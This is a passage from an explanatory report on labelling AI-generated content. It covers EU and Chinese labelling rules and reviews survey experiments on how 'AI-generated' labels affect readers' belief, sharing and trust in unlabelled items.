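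Several other measures in the Code address the losses described earlier. Signatories agree to keep existing metadata, where technically feasible, when someone feeds a marked file into their AI system. They must forbid users to remove marks and may not sell tools for removing them. They must offer a detector, normally for free. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or readable data in the file that names the right detector. Fact-checkers would then no longer need to try each company's tool in turn.

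By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance and Stability AI are not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50 if they offer generative AI systems in the EU. DLA Piper puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

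The largest gap is that Article 50 does not require platforms to label AI content that they only distribute for others. Reed Smith reports that, under the guidelines, these platforms are not deployers, though the guidelines encourage them to label such content. Instagram could therefore have labelled only 14% of Indicator's test items without breaching the article, even after August. Other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, still apply to platforms.

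### China's rules

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that generate AI content to add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public, and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. If there is none but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must say the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI.

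These three levels of certainty suit the evidence better than a single label, because a platform can still put a cautious notice on a file that has lost its metadata. However, the last level depends on the platform detecting AI content without a mark, and detectors make mistakes. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, but users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. This could help the authorities trace someone who used a Chinese service to deceive people, but not someone who ran a model at home.

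### Open-weight models and people who mean to deceive

EU law covers open-weight models only in part. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not AI models, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. A company that builds an image-generating website on an open-weight model must mark the website's output. But according to Reed Smith, the guidelines exclude open-source components that are not complete systems, including models. Someone who publishes only a model's weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything.

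A watermark like SynthID is added in a separate step after the image is generated, so a person running an open model at home can leave it out. Developers can instead build the watermark into the model, which makes it harder to avoid, although a skilled user who has the weights can still alter them. After the Code's second draft, WITNESS (2026) called for stronger requirements on open-weight models. Freshfields reports that the final version instead softened the requirements for model-level marking, and the law firm PLMJ describes a watermark in the model as a recommendation.

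The person who posts the fake flood picture probably has a legal duty to label it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, but the Commission considered in its draft guidelines that publishing a deepfake goes beyond such use. Someone who wants people to believe the picture will ignore the duty, and to enforce it the authorities would have to find a person who may be anonymous or outside the EU.

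The providers' duty is more useful against deceivers, because it doesn't rely on their honesty. ChatGPT marks the pictures it makes, so a deceiver who uses it has to know about the marks and remove them to avoid a label. Careless deceivers often won't do this, though determined ones can use an open model that adds no mark.

Labelling could still make a difference even if it caught only people careless enough to leave a provider's mark on their deceptive content. In the earlier example of 2,000 items, the platform labelled only 5 of the 100 deceptive ones, and the share of deceptive items among the unlabelled ones rose to 5.2%. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 still carried a provider's mark. If the platform labelled 10 of those 20, the share would fall to just under 5%. If it labelled all 20, the share would fall to 4.4%.

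## What an AI label changes about the item that carries it

Suppose the platform correctly labels the fake flood picture. Readers still have to notice the label, understand it and take it into account when they judge the picture, and they may share the picture anyway. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in online surveys.

### Noticing the label

Many readers miss a plain label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave each of 774 German adults one of three short texts about nutrition, all written by ChatGPT. About half of them saw a sentence directly below the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. When asked later whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, only 41.5% of those readers said it had, and only 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI.

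Some of the others may have read the note and forgotten it, because they had to rate the text and draft a message about it before they reached the question. They also had no reason to look for an author, but neither do most people scrolling through a feed. Readers with less education and less knowledge of nutrition were less likely to name AI.

Readers also rarely mentioned AI when they passed the AI-written advice on to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message about the text, 17 mentioned AI. Roughly half of the 569 had seen the label, so even if all 17 were in that half, only about 6% of that half mentioned AI.

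Irfan (2026) argues in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* that readers will notice labels even less as labels become more common. He compares them to website cookie banners, which many people now accept out of habit without reading. He wants regulators to test whether ordinary users can explain what a label means, not just whether a platform displays one.

It is plausible that people will get used to AI labels and stop noticing them, but the evidence comes from other kinds of warning. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites 2014 work by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people quickly got used to repeated warnings that looked alike, and treats AI labels as a similar case. In the experiments on AI labels described here, each person saw at most a dozen. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day, on a platform where 20% of posts are synthetic and two thirds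 of those carry a label, would see about 40 labels every day. If people get used to them, labels on harmless AI cartoons will make readers less likely to notice the label on a fake flood picture. That would be a reason to require visible labels only on deepfakes, as EU law does for images.

### What readers learn from the wording

A clear label informs the readers who see it. In an experiment in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, 389 participants rated how certain they were about the tool that had produced some content. Their average rating was 2.1 without a label, 3.6 with an ambiguous label and 5.7 with a clear one. Vague labels, such as the "suspected AI" notices that China requires, may therefore leave readers unsure.

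A label can describe how an item was made (a process label) or warn that it could mislead people (a harm label). *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

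Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34, enough to move the same person to about the 37th percentile.

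The process labels worked as intended, in that participants said labels mentioning AI helped them understand how the content was made more than "False" or "Misleading" did. But participants also said that "AI-generated" helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true, although that label doesn't address truth. A few said they had missed the banner at first, even though they were shown only one post.

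### Belief in accurate and inaccurate items

All the images in those experiments were misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement, but platforms also label accurate content. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the article.

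Readers of the labelled version rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but they supported it just as much as other readers did and were no more worried about misinformation in online news. One label therefore did not make people distrustful in general, although months of seeing labels might have a different effect.

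Part of the fall in perceived accuracy may reflect unfamiliarity with AI. Wang and colleagues gave a random half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before showing them the article. Their results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in this group and about 0.24 in the rest. When the survey ran in mid-2024, about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect may have shrunk since.

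*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested whether the label affects true and false items differently. In the first experiment, almost 2,000 Americans rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their own willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were false, and each had a human-written and a ChatGPT-written version. An AI label lowered the ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.56 points for a label saying "False". The AI label's effect was similar for true and false headlines. It was also similar for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled, so participants were reacting to the label rather than the writing.

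A label that lowers accuracy ratings equally for true and false headlines does not help readers tell them apart. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Lowering both ratings by the same amount leaves that gap unchanged and only makes readers more sceptical of everything that carries the label.

### An experiment in which labels helped false posts

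Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* reports a worse result, with labels narrowing the gap in perceived credibility between accurate and false posts. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four of them accurate and four repeating rumours that an official Chinese website had debunked. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice at the top, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

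The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. Lin and Zhang call this a "truth-falsity crossover effect". They suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which makes a factual-sounding rumour more convincing, but also as cold, which makes the careful explanations in accurate posts less convincing. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries. Consistent with this explanation, the notice raised belief in the false food posts less among participants with negative attitudes to AI, but the false disease posts showed no such pattern.

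The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and a simpler one also fits the results. Lin and Zhang chose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility in a trial run, and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice just made readers less sure of their judgement, ratings of both kinds of post would move towards the middle of the scale, and the result would look the same.

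Other experiments have found that labels lower belief in false items, including headlines (Altay and Gilardi) and social media posts with AI-generated images (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). The second study showed 1,354 people 24 simulated posts and asked whether each claim was true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images, and half of the claims were false. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. The crossover may be real for science posts in China, but the experiment that found it used only four false posts and has not been repeated, so it is weak evidence that labels generally make falsehoods more convincing.

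### Persuasion and sharing

A text can change a reader's mind even when the reader doubts it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the third no author. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand.

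Of the participants who were told who wrote the message, 92% believed what they were told. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no detectable difference to this increase, which was 0.11 points larger with the label than without it (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96). The data are compatible with a label that removes up to about a sixth of the persuasive effect, but not with one that removes half. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

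The wording "expert AI model" may have helped the AI because it is a recommendation as well as a disclosure. A platform would not put it on a post. The messages were also factual and free of known errors, unlike much political persuasion.

Other studies have found that people are less persuaded by a message when they think it comes from AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports Ji and Zhang's finding that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 participants talked to a language model about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The conversations weakened belief in the theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases, AI was correcting a falsehood, so a label that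 made it less persuasive would have left more people misinformed.

Labels that only mention AI seem to have little effect on what people say they would share. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-generated" had no significant effect on willingness to share, like or comment on the misleading post. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI, such as "False" and "Manipulated", reduced willingness to share. König and colleagues found that readers who had noticed the note about ChatGPT were less willing to share the text than those who had missed it, but people who check who wrote a text may be more careful about sharing anyway.

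These are all statements of intention. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms apply EU law, cites two 2026 papers reporting that engagement can fall when content is labelled. It points out that this could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI, as in the model by Wu and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

Putting the results for text on a common scale removes some of the disagreement. The table gives the fall in rated accuracy, credibility or trust as a share of each scale's range.

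| Experiment | Items per person | Participants | Fall caused by the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 article | British probability sample | 4.1% |
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 16 headlines | US volunteers | 4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | 10 headlines | US and UK volunteers | 2.4% |
| Lin and Zhang, accurate posts only | 8 posts | Users of a Chinese survey site | 5.2% |
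| König and colleagues | 1 text | German survey panel | 2.8%, not significant |

König and colleagues concluded that the note had no effect on ratings, but their estimate is within the range of the others. They designed the study to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations and measured a fall of 0.14. Most readers missed the note, so we would expect a small average effect even if those who saw it reacted clearly.

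Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier findings were mixed partly because researchers relied on opt-in samples of people who volunteer for online surveys. They drew a probability sample at random from a list of British addresses. But Altay and Gilardi's volunteers reacted almost exactly as strongly in the first experiment, so sampling seems to explain little of the variation in the table. It may matter more for Gallegos and colleagues, who recruited from a survey site whose users are relatively familiar with AI-generated text. If familiarity makes people less wary of AI labels, as the explanation in Wang and colleagues' study seems to have done, such a sample would show a weaker effect than the general public.

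Whether a label appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and policy support in the same readers, and only accuracy fell. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author rather than a human. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far arguments moved people, which can differ from how persuasive people judge them to be.

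AI labels should matter more for pictures than for arguments, because a photograph of a flood is evidence of the flood only if a camera recorded it, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. The experiments do not clearly show this difference. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in claims with misleading images by only 0.14 standard deviations, the same as König and colleagues' estimate for trust in accurate text. Some people missed the banner, and others may have had separate reasons to believe the caption. A fair comparison would need to present the same claim as text and as a picture, with the same label on both.

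An AI label may matter more when people can compare items. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which people trusted AI-written content less only when they believed the items around it were a mix of AI-written and human-written. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Longoni and colleagues. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when participants saw both AI and human labels. Real feeds are mixed, so experiments that show each person a single item may understate the effect on readers who notice the label.

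### Reading a label about origin as a verdict on truth

Critics of AI labels object that readers use them to judge truth, although the labels only describe origin. Experiments largely support this objection. Labels lowered belief in true headlines, an ordinary news article and true claims with AI illustrations. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups of 18 people in total, half said they would view content more negatively if it had an AI label. But readers do not treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false". In Altay and Gilardi's study, the "AI-generated" label lowered ratings only about a third as much as the "false" label did.

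Whether readers are right to disbelieve a labelled item depends on the item. They are right to disbelieve the fake flood picture, because nothing else supports its claim, but wrong to disbelieve an accurate story because the newspaper illustrated it with AI. Readers can also be wrong to treat AI labels in general as a sign of deception. In the earlier example of 2,000 items, 2.7% of the labelled items were deceptive, compared with 5.2% of the unlabelled ones.

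Defenders of labelling reply that a label can include how AI was used. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, supports this. Without an explanation, participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label no longer had a significant effect on ratings.

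Other research also suggests that readers care how much of the work AI did. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated summaries of research papers. They rated summaries disclosed as human-written and AI-edited highest for clarity, and those disclosed as entirely AI-written lowest for quality and trust. For images, a platform could make some of these distinctions automatically by reading the digitalSourceType field in the C2PA manifest.

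A platform would struggle to reproduce Altay and Gilardi's experiment, though. They explained the label in advance, asked participants what it meant and then repeated the explanation. A label in a feed has room for only a few words, and a longer disclosure can reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. For lifestyle articles, the average trust score was 9.9 with no disclosure, 10.2 with one line and 9.2 with the detailed version. For political articles, the three scores were nearly the same.

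Giving more detail about how AI was used also doesn't establish whether the content is true. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI-generated content as false, and Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that such labels would lower belief more than "AI-generated" alone. Lin and Zhang propose adding a note that nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested this. A platform can apply an AI label automatically when it finds a manifest or a watermark, but it can't call the flood picture misleading until someone finds out how high the water rose.

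## Whether labelling some items raises trust in the rest

A label on the fake flood picture may also change how readers judge the pictures around it. Someone who notices that the platform labels AI images may decide that an unlabelled picture must be real. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a missing label is slight evidence that a picture is real. Researchers have tested whether readers trust unlabelled items more, by how much, and which items benefit.

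### Warnings on false headlines

The idea comes from research on fact-checking, not AI labels. In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Twelve headlines were true and twelve were fabricated. For one group, six of the fabricated headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election. The other group saw no warnings. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

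The warning lowered the ratings of headlines that carried it by 0.032 (95% CI 0.013 to 0.052). Ratings of headlines without a warning rose by 0.011 (0.005 to 0.018), about a third as much. This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about as large for false headlines as for true ones. Unflagged false headlines had an average rating of 0.229, compared with 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings, and true headlines averaged 0.542, compared with 0.530.

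Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the notice or did not understand it. But some clearly reasoned as the theory assumes. Of the participants asked about headlines without a warning, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

Participants reacted far less than a fully informed reader would have. Eighteen headlines had no warning, and 12 of them were true. A reader who knew only those numbers would put the chance that an unflagged headline was true at 67%, up from 50%. Ratings rose by about one hundredth of the scale. Accuracy ratings aren't probabilities, and participants didn't know how many headlines were false or how many of those had a warning. Still, the result doesn't suggest that people, on average, read too much into a missing warning.

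### Stamping true headlines as well

If a missing warning could mean either "checked and found true" or "not checked yet", marking the true headlines should remove the ambiguity. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 1,568 people who said they would share political content on social media. They asked each person whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false.

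This time the warning was hard to miss. The word "FALSE" appeared in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what the stamps meant. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline:

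| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

People were more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones, when the only stamp in use was "FALSE". Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% with both kinds.

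The reason is the share of unstamped headlines that were true. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 16 true headlines and 4 false ones had no stamp, so 80% of the unstamped headlines were true. With both stamps, 4 of each were left unstamped, and the share returned to 50%. Likewise, in a feed where AI labels and credentials have equal coverage, readers learn nothing from a missing mark.

Based on the arithmetic, the last column should have stayed the same, but it fell. Pennycook and colleagues take the fall as a sign that sharing depends on more than belief. People may also worry, for instance, about how they will look to their friends if they share something dubious. The "TRUE" stamps had the drawback of making people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

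Even without the "TRUE" stamps, the warnings did more good than harm in this study. Averaged over all 16 false headlines, willingness to share was 29.8% with no stamps, 21.1% with "FALSE" stamps and 17.0% with both. But the "FALSE" stamps covered three quarters of the false headlines, a larger share than real fact-checkers could check.

These results do not carry over directly to AI labels. A fact-checker's warning is about veracity, so a reader may take its absence to mean that a headline has passed a check. The absence of an AI label suggests at most that an image is real, not that its caption is true. A platform can also add an AI label as soon as someone uploads a file, provided the file still has its manifest or watermark. According to a leaked Facebook email from 2017, the company needed more than three days to add its notice after fact-checkers disputed a story, and the story circulated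 without a warning in the meantime.

### AI labels on half of the AI images

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran a closely similar study with AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in Instagram's style, mostly about politics. Six posts had news photographs of real events, and six had images made or altered with AI, which the researchers found through fact-checks by the German news agency dpa. One of the AI images showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

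One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The label was "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other, and both came with a line of text stating that the post contained AI-generated media. After each post, participants rated whether the event in the image had really taken place, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

Labelled images lost 0.091 with "AI-generated" and 0.093 with "Misleading", both slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Wittenberg and colleagues found similar falls of 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, averaged over all the labels in each of their two experiments. But each participant saw only one post, so those experiments could not detect any effect on other posts.

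Unlabelled images gained 0.019 (95% CI 0.006 to 0.031) when other images were labelled. This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth as large as the fall for labelled images, compared with a third in the headline experiments.

As with the headlines in 2017, half of the posts in this experiment were fake, and half of the fakes were marked. A fully informed reader with no other clues would have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, participants became about two points more confident. Starting from even odds, a careful reader would gain the same two points if the platform labelled only about 7% of AI images. Either many participants missed the labels, or they did not trust the platform to label everything.

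Other evidence suggests that people may distrust unlabelled images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked survey participants whether some AI images had lacked a label. In the group where every AI image was labelled, 67% had the impression that some were not. The question may have prompted that impression, but people who believe some AI images go unlabelled have little reason to treat an unlabelled image as real.

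Pawelczyk and colleagues also analysed the two kinds of unlabelled image separately. Belief in news photographs rose by a statistically significant 0.024, while the 0.011 rise for AI images was not significant. The photographs showed real events, so believing them more made participants more accurate, whereas believing the AI images more would have made participants easier to deceive.

The difference between the two gains was not significant either, so the study does not show that only the photographs benefited. The researchers calculated the sample size needed to detect effects of 15 percentage points, far larger than these, and they describe the study as underpowered for this comparison. Their participants were 31 years old on average and unusually skilled at using the internet. Only four of the 877 were 65 or older, so the study provides almost no evidence about how older users interpret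 a missing label.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the German study's main finding with more than twelve times as many participants, which makes it less likely that the German result was a fluke. In its two survey experiments, 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people considered the unlabelled content more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

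### Studies that found little or no effect

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) examined AI images that escape labelling. It found that seeing labelled AI images made people hardly any more likely overall to think that a later, unlabelled AI image was human-made.

They explain this by two reactions that cancel out. Suppose a reader scrolls past several labelled AI images and then reaches an unlabelled copy of the fake flood picture. The reader may think that the platform labels AI images, so this one is probably a photograph. But the labels have also reminded the reader how many AI images there are, which is a reason to doubt this one too.

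This could also explain why the gain for AI images in the German study was so small. But the total would also be near zero if labels had no effect on later images, so the explanation depends on how well the researchers separated the two reactions. If they are right, the balance could differ elsewhere. A platform that advertised its labelling as complete would presumably strengthen the first reaction, and one that told users to watch out for AI fakes would strengthen the second.

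For text, Altay and Gilardi found in both of their experiments that labelling some headlines had no significant effect on ratings of the unlabelled ones. In one condition of the first experiment, they labelled only half of the AI-written headlines, as a real platform might, and ratings of the other half did not rise significantly. In another condition, they labelled every false headline "False", which should have given readers good reason to believe the rest, but ratings of the unlabelled true headlines did not rise significantly either.

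The experiment appears not to have reproduced the implied truth effect, possibly because it was too small to detect it. It had about 400 people in each condition, and half of them rated their willingness to share instead of accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues had more than 5,000 people in two conditions and found a rise of only about 1% of the scale.

In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained an estimated 0.04 points on a six-point scale (95% CI −0.04 to 0.11), or 0.8% of the scale's range (−0.8% to 2.2%). This interval includes the gains in the German study (1.9%) and the 2017 headline study (1.1%), so the result does not contradict them.

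The design also made an effect hard to detect. The researchers told everyone, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label. The control group saw no labels, so they had good reason to assume that humans had written all the headlines. The people who saw labels therefore had no better reason than the control group to trust the unlabelled headlines.

There may be a more general reason to expect weaker effects for text. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people assume by default that humans wrote unlabelled headlines. If so, labelling other headlines can do little to strengthen that belief. Trust may have more room to rise for pictures, because many people already suspect that they are AI-generated.

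### Real photographs with false captions

A missing AI label can also make a false claim beside a real photograph more believable. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues could test this because it paired human-made and AI-generated images with true and false claims. About half of its participants came from the US and half from the EU.

A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw a label on every AI image. For a third group, two of the six posts in each combination were labelled incorrectly, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did. The main analysis compared the control group with the other two groups combined. The table gives the change in correct answers for a typical post, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

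| Image | Claim | Change in correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | About +3 percentage points |
| AI-generated | True | About −5 points |
| Human-made | False | About −3 points |
| Human-made | True | About +1 point, not significant |

As described earlier, the labels lowered belief in claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, by roughly as much as they helped people reject false claims with AI images. The effect on unlabelled images may have been slightly larger than the table shows, because one in six of the human-made images in the two label groups carried a label by mistake.

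The miscaptioned flood photograph is a post of this kind. Better labelling of AI images can't stop readers from treating the missing label as support for the caption, because the photograph is real and shouldn't have an AI label. If a platform labelled every AI image, readers would have more reason to be sure that the photograph is real, and might find the caption more convincing.

The researchers also measured sensitivity, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, whatever their general tendency to believe or disbelieve. With z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

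sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

A person who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards belief or disbelief, that is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The labels seem to have made people slightly worse at the task overall, or at least no better.

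Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelling increased belief in false claims with real photographs. People may misread the label as a judgement on whether a claim is true, and assume that the platform has labelled every false claim. Or the labels may draw their limited attention to AI, so that they check less carefully for older tricks such as using a photograph out of context.

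The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers asked participants to find posts with false claims, and told the two label groups that the platform used a system to label images that might be AI-generated. Participants could reasonably have taken the labels as hints about which posts contained false claims. Someone scrolling a feed for entertainment isn't looking for false claims, and might not use the labels this way or make the same mistake.

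Results from the group that saw some wrong labels do not show whether unlabelled AI images gain trust too. This group believed false claims with AI images more often than people who saw a label on every AI image, as expected when a third of these images had no label. But the fitted model implies that the group rejected such claims barely more often than the control group, even though two thirds of the AI images still had a label. Either the unlabelled images had become more believable or people had started to ignore the labels, and the comparison between groups cannot distinguish the two.

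### Which kind of trust rises

The experiments asked different questions, which accounts for some of their disagreements. "Perceived authenticity" can mean that a person thinks an image is not AI-made, or that the event in it took place. The German study asked about the event, so its measure is closer to veracity, in the sense used here, than the name suggests. Sanderson and colleagues asked about human involvement in making the image. The table sorts the results by the kind of unlabelled item that might gain:

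| Unlabelled item | Would more belief be justified? | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, true claim | Yes | Found by Pawelczyk and colleagues, not by Höltervennhoff and colleagues |
| AI image that escaped labelling | No | Small and not significant in the German study, near zero for Sanderson and colleagues |
| Real photograph, false claim | Only about the photograph's origin | Found by Höltervennhoff and colleagues |

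The disagreement in the first row is hard to explain. The fitted model implies that only about 36% of people in the US and EU survey already believed the true claims, so there was room for belief to rise. The results may differ because the two surveys used different kinds of claim. In the German study, the picture showed the event, so evidence that the picture was real was strong evidence that the event had happened. In the US and EU survey, people judged the caption's claim, such as whether somebody had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl, and a real photograph of an animal is weaker evidence for that.

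This explanation does not account for why false captions gained when true ones did not. Each row of the table is also based on only a few different images, so some of the pattern may come from the particular posts the researchers chose.

Critics of AI labels mostly worry about the middle row, where the evidence is weakest. The harm in the last row has the best support so far, although the evidence comes from a single survey.

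### When labels do more good than harm

Suppose that AI labels lower belief in labelled fakes by d and raise belief in unlabelled fakes by u. If the platform labels a share r of the fakes, the average change in belief across all of them is:

average change = (1 − r)u − rd

The two effects cancel out when r = u / (u + d). Below that level of coverage, labelling makes people believe fakes more on average.

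The German study puts d at 0.091. For u, we can use either its estimate for unlabelled AI images alone (0.011) or its more precise estimate for all unlabelled images (0.019). The table uses the coverage rates that Indicator measured in March 2026, which were 14% for Instagram and 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest.

| Share of fakes labelled | Average change in belief if u = 0.011 | Average change if u = 0.019 |
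|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.006 | +0.014 |
| 14% | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| 33% | −0.023 | −0.017 |
| 67% | −0.057 | −0.055 |
| 90% | −0.081 | −0.080 |

The effects cancel out at 11% coverage with the lower value of u and at 17% with the higher one. The confidence interval for the higher value of u gives a range of 6% to 25% coverage. Fact-checkers' warnings need more coverage than this to do more good than harm. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third of false headlines, and their figures imply 26% for accuracy ratings and 32% for sharing.

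At high coverage, the direct effect easily outweighs the indirect one. The results for low coverage are less certain, because the table assumes that u is the same at every level of coverage, and u is probably smaller when the platform labels few fakes. If a platform labels only 5% of AI images, careful readers would conclude almost nothing from a missing label, and others would seldom see a label at all. If u instead grew in proportion to coverage, reaching 0.019 at the 50% tested in the experiment, labelling would reduce average belief in fakes at every level of coverage. The German study tested only one level, so it doesn't show which assumption is better.

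Labels could more plausibly do net harm if a platform labels many harmless AI items but few deceptive ones. In the earlier example of 2,000 items, the platform labelled 60% of harmless AI items but only 5% of deceptive ones. Overall it labelled 46% of AI items, close to the 50% in the experiment, so its users would have similar grounds for trusting unlabelled items. But nearly all the deceptive items would be unlabelled, so the first row of the table would apply to them, and belief in deceptive items would rise by an average of 0.006 to 0.014.

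That is about 1% of the scale, which is too little to notice in any one reader. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the absolute size of the rise still matters, not only its ratio to the direct effect, because a small increase in belief could add up across all the unlabelled misleading posts. The rise would disappear if the platform labelled between 11% and 17% of deceptive items. In the variation where 20 of the 100 deceptive items still carried a provider's mark, labelling all 20 would remove the rise, but labelling 10 would not.

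This sum leaves out real photographs, which are much more common than fakes in most feeds. In the feed of 1,000 pictures, 200 are synthetic, and the platform labels 30% of those. For simplicity, this calculation treats all the synthetic pictures as fakes and assumes all the photographs have true captions. Multiplying each effect in the German study by the number of pictures gives a total fall in belief of 5.5 for the 60 labelled fakes, and total rises of 1.5 for the 140 unlabelled fakes and 19.2 for the 800 photographs. On these figures, labelling mainly makes people more confident in real pictures, which is a benefit.

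The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues gives a less favourable result. Labels lowered belief in each false post with an AI image about as much as they raised belief in each false post with a human-made image, and they did not raise belief in true posts with real photographs. On these figures, labels would reduce belief in false claims overall only if people saw more labelled AI fakes than real photographs with false captions. That comparison leaves out accurate posts with AI illustrations, which labels would lead some people to disbelieve.

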